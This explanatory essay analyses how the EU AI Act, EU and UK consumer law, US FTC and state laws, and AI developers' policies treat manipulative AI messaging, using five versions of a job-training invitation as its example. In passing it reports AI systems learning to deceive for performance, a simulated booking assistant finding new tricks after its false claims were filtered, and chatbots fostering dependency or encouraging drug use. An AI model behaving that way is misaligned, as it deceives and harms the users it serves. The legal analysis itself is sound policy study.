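Lawmakers can forbid a practice that a job centre can only warn people about, but they have to define it so that a regulator can prove a violation even when the firm denies it. That makes some of the philosophers' tests hard to use. On Noggle's account, version 3 of Maya's invitation is manipulative only if the firm thinks its survey result doesn't deserve the attention the message gives it, and an inspector could seldom find out what the firm thinks. Lawmakers rely more on things that leave evidence, such as false statements, missing information and financial losses.

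### Forbidden techniques under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerable people. National authorities have been able to enforce both since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

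To apply Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must show that an AI system used a forbidden technique, that the technique materially distorted someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them with examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

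The Act's ban covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, and they can be covered even if the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The European Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", because a system may learn to deceive when deception improves its performance. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, and usually for "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce by accident. The training firm might rely on that exception if its model made up a survey once, but its case would be much weaker if its software kept sending the invented survey because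 it drew the most clicks.

Article 5 applies only if the AI system itself uses the technique. It wouldn't apply if a copywriter wrote version 4 and ordinary mailing software sent it, even though Maya would read the same words.

### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The European Commission takes "material distortion" to mean a substantial effect on someone's behaviour. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting the choice. The regulator only has to prove that the technique was capable of changing someone's mind, not that it did.

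Regulators normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets. If a message is tailored so closely that the average is not very informative, they can consider the individual instead. This makes average effects from persuasion experiments less decisive.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must also be significant, so the few seconds each recipient loses on the firm's invitation wouldn't count, however many people receive it.

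In the guidelines' examples, whether an app breaks the law depends largely on harm. A companion app could break the law if it made users so emotionally dependent that some became suicidal, but not if it merely used a humanlike manner to keep people engaged, without other manipulation likely to harm them seriously. By this standard, the "one more thing" hook, which kept people chatting for about 82 extra seconds, would be legal unless it contributed to serious harm.

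The European Commission considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation and ask whether the users had agreed to it.

The EU doesn't always require proof of harm. On 2 December 2026 it began to enforce bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) doesn't require significant harm. Lawmakers could leave out that requirement because these practices are much easier to describe than manipulation and have few legitimate uses that a ban might block by mistake.

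### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It requires material distortion and significant harm. The system doesn't have to impair an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find it harder to protect themselves.

Maya may well qualify, because the European Commission says that temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it, so a ban on a companion app that exploited lonely users would have to rest on Article 5(1)(a) instead. Version 5 closely resembles an example in the Commission's guidelines, in which an algorithm directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who may be desperate.

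### What counts as lawful persuasion

The guidelines describe persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them free to decide. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and neither is personalising it. Even a subliminal method can be acceptable if people knowingly agree to it, for example to learn a language faster.

The European Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a poor way to distinguish the two, because honest persuasion can leave people worse off and manipulation can benefit them.

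A system manipulates consumers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Version 5 doesn't raise the price, but its 1 a.m. timing works in much the same way.

These rules have been tested little in practice. There seems to be no published decision applying either manipulation ban, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not manipulative messages. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for breaking the rules as high and partly subjective. Some governments have also been slow to prepare. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

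### Consumer law in the EU and Britain

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a purchasing decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. It doesn't require the harm to be significant, and it applies whether a person or a model wrote the message.

In 2013 the Court of Justice held that such decisions include entering a shop, so going to a sales talk probably counts too. Version 4 gives false information and hides its commercial purpose, and the directive treats either as misleading if it is likely to affect the decision. The firm would breach the directive even if Maya enjoyed the evening and bought nothing.

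The rule on aggressive practices comes closer to covering what version 5 adds. One factor is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. But the trader must also use harassment, coercion or undue influence, and one email about the rent might not count as any of these. Data protection law also limits the firm, which would need a legal basis for analysing Maya's posts and would have to analyse them fairly and openly.

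Britain replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the new law, people can count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. In November 2025 it opened its first cases under these powers, against eight companies, over practices such as hidden fees and misleading time-limited offers.

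### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and it would not apply until a year after entering into force.

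The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). A regulator could act against an invented "only eight seats left" on a booking page without showing that the claim had misled anyone. It is less clear whether an email such as Maya's counts as an "interface".

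*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This may be the most important change for companion apps, because regulators could then object to a deceptive message that kept someone chatting, even if it never led them to spend money.

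The proposal gives less protection against addictive features, including some AI interactions, because companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies have deliberately tested on them. The Commission considered having these features off by default but decided against it, partly because it might disrupt companies' business models.

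The Commission also left out a rule that would have applied to version 5. In its 2025 consultation, it mentioned advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The published text instead bans advertising based on profiles of minors or on especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. Fear about the rent isn't on that list, though a regulator might treat inferred anxiety as health data.

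Maya could still benefit from a new definition of vulnerability, which includes misfortunes serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. But many people who are tired, worried or lonely would not meet the definition, even though, as Domínguez de Olazábal argues, such states can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

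### Deception and companion chatbots in the United States

The United States has no general law against manipulation, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

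Version 4 probably fails the deception test. Version 5's line about the rent is harder to challenge, because it states nothing false and Maya could avoid any injury by not buying the course.

The FTC has applied these powers and related laws to dark patterns. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not find that the companies had broken the law.

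State laws on companion chatbots mainly deal with disclosure and suicide. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires the chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires disclosure when a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, and a reminder at least every three hours for users known to be minors. Both states require procedures for responding to suicidal users.

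An AI label made little difference in the persuasion experiments, and people can become attached to a companion even when they know it is an AI. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. Washington State's House Bill 2225, introduced in 2026, addresses manipulation more directly. It lists "manipulative engagement techniques", such as excessive praise meant to prolong use, but the list protects only minors.

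Texas has a narrower ban, in force since January 2026, on AI systems intentionally designed or deployed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Because the ban requires intent, it would be difficult to enforce in the case of a chatbot that had learned to encourage drug use because some users rewarded it. The EU ban could apply to such a chatbot.

### A right not to be manipulated

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He thinks manipulation fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate, and often leaves them worse off because they usually know more about their own lives than the manipulator. In an earlier article, he compared some manipulation to theft because it takes people's money without their real consent.

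One objection is that firms can't obey a rule they can't understand. If philosophers disagree about version 3, a small training company can hardly be sure whether it may send it. A broad right could also cover ordinary advertising, political speeches and charity appeals, and officials might use it against speech they dislike. This worry is stronger in the United States, where even a plain lie can have constitutional protection. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Misleading advertising has no such protection, so a right limited to commerce would be much safer than one that covered politics.

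Sunstein accepts that vagueness and overreach are serious risks, and suggests starting with particular practices, such as hidden fees. The EU's proposed blacklist follows this approach. Lists are easier to enforce, but software can find tricks that nobody has listed, as the simulated booking assistant did when researchers filtered out its false claims. A workable law probably needs a general rule for new tricks as well as a list of familiar ones. Courts already apply vague words such as "unfair", and their decisions gradually clarify what those words mean.

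### What AI developers forbid and measure

Developers can set stricter rules than the law does. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or run political campaigns. Anthropic forbids targeting voters with messages based on their individual profiles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows them to write general political arguments but not ones crafted to manipulate a particular person or demographic group.

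In experiments, a good generic argument usually persuaded people about as well as a tailored one, so the rule on targeting may do more to protect privacy than to limit persuasion.

Developers also struggle to tell when a customer breaks their rules, since a request to mention a survey doesn't show whether the survey took place.

Developers separately test whether their models could cause severe harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. This is consistent with the finding that the model could change many participants' minds, because the threshold concerns much greater harm.

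OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, but the company dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers only risks that meet several criteria, including being measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

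By those criteria the decision makes sense. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Older Americans' reported losses to online fraud in 2024 would fall far short, even if AI had caused all of them. But manipulation can do great damage through many smaller losses, and a framework built for catastrophes won't cover them. OpenAI still has to assess its most advanced models for harmful manipulation because it signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists this among four risks that signatories must assess.

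### The five invitations under EU law

Suppose that Maya lives in the EU and that an AI system wrote and sent all five invitations.

| Version | Philosophical verdict | AI Act | Current EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Not manipulative on most accounts | Lawful | Lawful |
| 3 | Disputed | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| 4 | Manipulative on nearly every account | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Probably unlawful, as misleading |
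| 5 | Manipulative on nearly every account | Strongest case for a ban, but only if significant harm is likely | Probably unlawful, as misleading and perhaps aggressive |

Version 4 uses a deceptive technique and leaves Maya unable to make an informed decision about her evening. Harm is harder to establish. Losing $4,000 could be serious for someone without a job, but the firm could say that she chose to buy after the firm told her the price at the talk, and that the invitation took up only her evening. A regulator could reply that the firm used the invitation to bring her to the sale.

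It is also unclear how likely the harm has to be. If one recipient in 10,000 buys the course, any given recipient will almost certainly lose nothing, but among 100,000 recipients about ten will buy it. A regulator that looked at the whole campaign would have a stronger case, especially if the course was worthless. If the course cost $40, or led Maya to a job she loved, version 4 would probably fall outside the ban, though it would still be manipulative.

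Version 5 adds the exploitation of her unemployment, so Article 5(1)(b) could apply as well. Her circumstances also make a $4,000 loss more serious.

The gap is widest if the firm removes the fake survey and mentions the sale, but keeps the line about the rent and the 1 a.m. timing. The message would contain nothing false, but it would still count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. The AI Act would ban it only if significant harm was likely, and consumer law would ban it only if a court accepted that one well-timed email was aggressive or otherwise unfair.
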